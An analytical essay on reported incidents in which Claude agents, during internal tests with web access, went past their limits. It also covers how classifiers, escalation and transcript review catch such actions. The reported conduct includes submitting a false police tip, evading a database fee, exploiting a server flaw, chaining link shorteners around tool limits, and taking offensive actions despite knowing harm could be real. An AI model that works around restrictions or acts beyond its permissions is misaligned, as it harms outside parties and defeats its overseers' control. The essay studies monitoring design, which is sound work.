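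According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's rules for the test forbade Claude to use logins or personal data, open accounts, buy anything or send destructive submissions, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions." A list of banned actions doesn't cover actions its writer didn't think of. Auto mode's classifier instead treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user permits it. It is uncertain whether the classifier would have stopped the tip, because the instruction to carry out tasks on random webpages looks a lot like permission, and the classifier's most common error is mistaking such evidence for consent.

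### Why it took so long to find

In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) explains how Anthropic found most of the cases. In July it began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, then widened the review to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It searched for the most severe incidents until it found no more, then looked for milder ones. This order is sensible, but it delays the discovery of incidents such as a single false message to the police.

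Random sampling probably wouldn't have found the tip faster. If one transcript in 10,000 contains something like it, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Searching every transcript for submitted forms with software could have found it the same day. A narrower search for messages to government addresses could have missed it, because the police website's address ends in .com rather than .gov. Anthropic hasn't published how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it checked, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

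Simple measures of scope fail in different ways in the report's other cases. Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. A spending limit would have stopped an agent that paid the fee but not one that avoided it. Claude also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a university's server. Because this affected only one machine, a rule against gaining new access fits better than a count of affected systems. In a third kind of case, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Each link is trivial, so the pattern is visible only in a running total or in the refusals that came before it.

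Anthropic describes most of these cases as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. That suggests involving a person whenever an agent meets a refusal and then tries another route, regardless of scope. Auto mode waits for three blocks in a row before involving a person, and tells Claude not to evade the block in the meantime. Anthropic is stricter in its own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task wastes more work when the alarm is false, but prevents a persistent agent from trying again.

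Relying on the agent to recognise real consequences would be risky. After more serious incidents in which Claude attacked outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works. The new tools blocked every case in the October report, according to Rijo. That is an easy test, because engineers can design for known cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave auto mode a harder test by using attacks that Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed.

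### How agents differ from posts

The October cases and the software examples make it possible to compare agents with posts more exactly.

| | Posts | Software releases | Agents' actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can observe early | Views, shares and reports from the first viewers | Failures among the first users | Recipients, amounts and permissions before the action, but often nothing afterwards |
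| What they can reverse | Future spread, but not past views | The version in use, but not lost data | Anything from all of it (a file edit) to almost none (a police tip) |
| Who bears the delay | The author and the audience | Developers, and users waiting for the new version | The person who gave the agent the task |

As a post spreads, its viewers know they have seen it and can report it. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Outsiders can help when they notice something and can tell whose agent did it. For example, the operator of da.gd, one of the link-shortening services, contacted Anthropic. But a small business that receives one odd enquiry has little reason to suspect an AI and is even less likely to know which company runs it.

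A person who reads the transcript after a payment has gone through cannot prevent it. Reviewing transcripts afterward is mainly useful for changing the rules before the next run, much as platforms review random samples to find out what their triggers miss.

Delay also gives the person waiting for an agent a reason to skip review, and unlike the author of a held post, that person often can. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with review skipped. The person who skips it may also suffer little from a mistake, since a wrongly deleted branch can belong to a colleague, and the false tip could have wasted a detective's afternoon. Claude Code lets a company's administrators turn auto mode off or fix the default for everyone, and lets organisations add actions that the classifier must never approve. These controls protect colleagues from each other's agents, but the Philadelphia police had no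 comparable control over Anthropic's agents.
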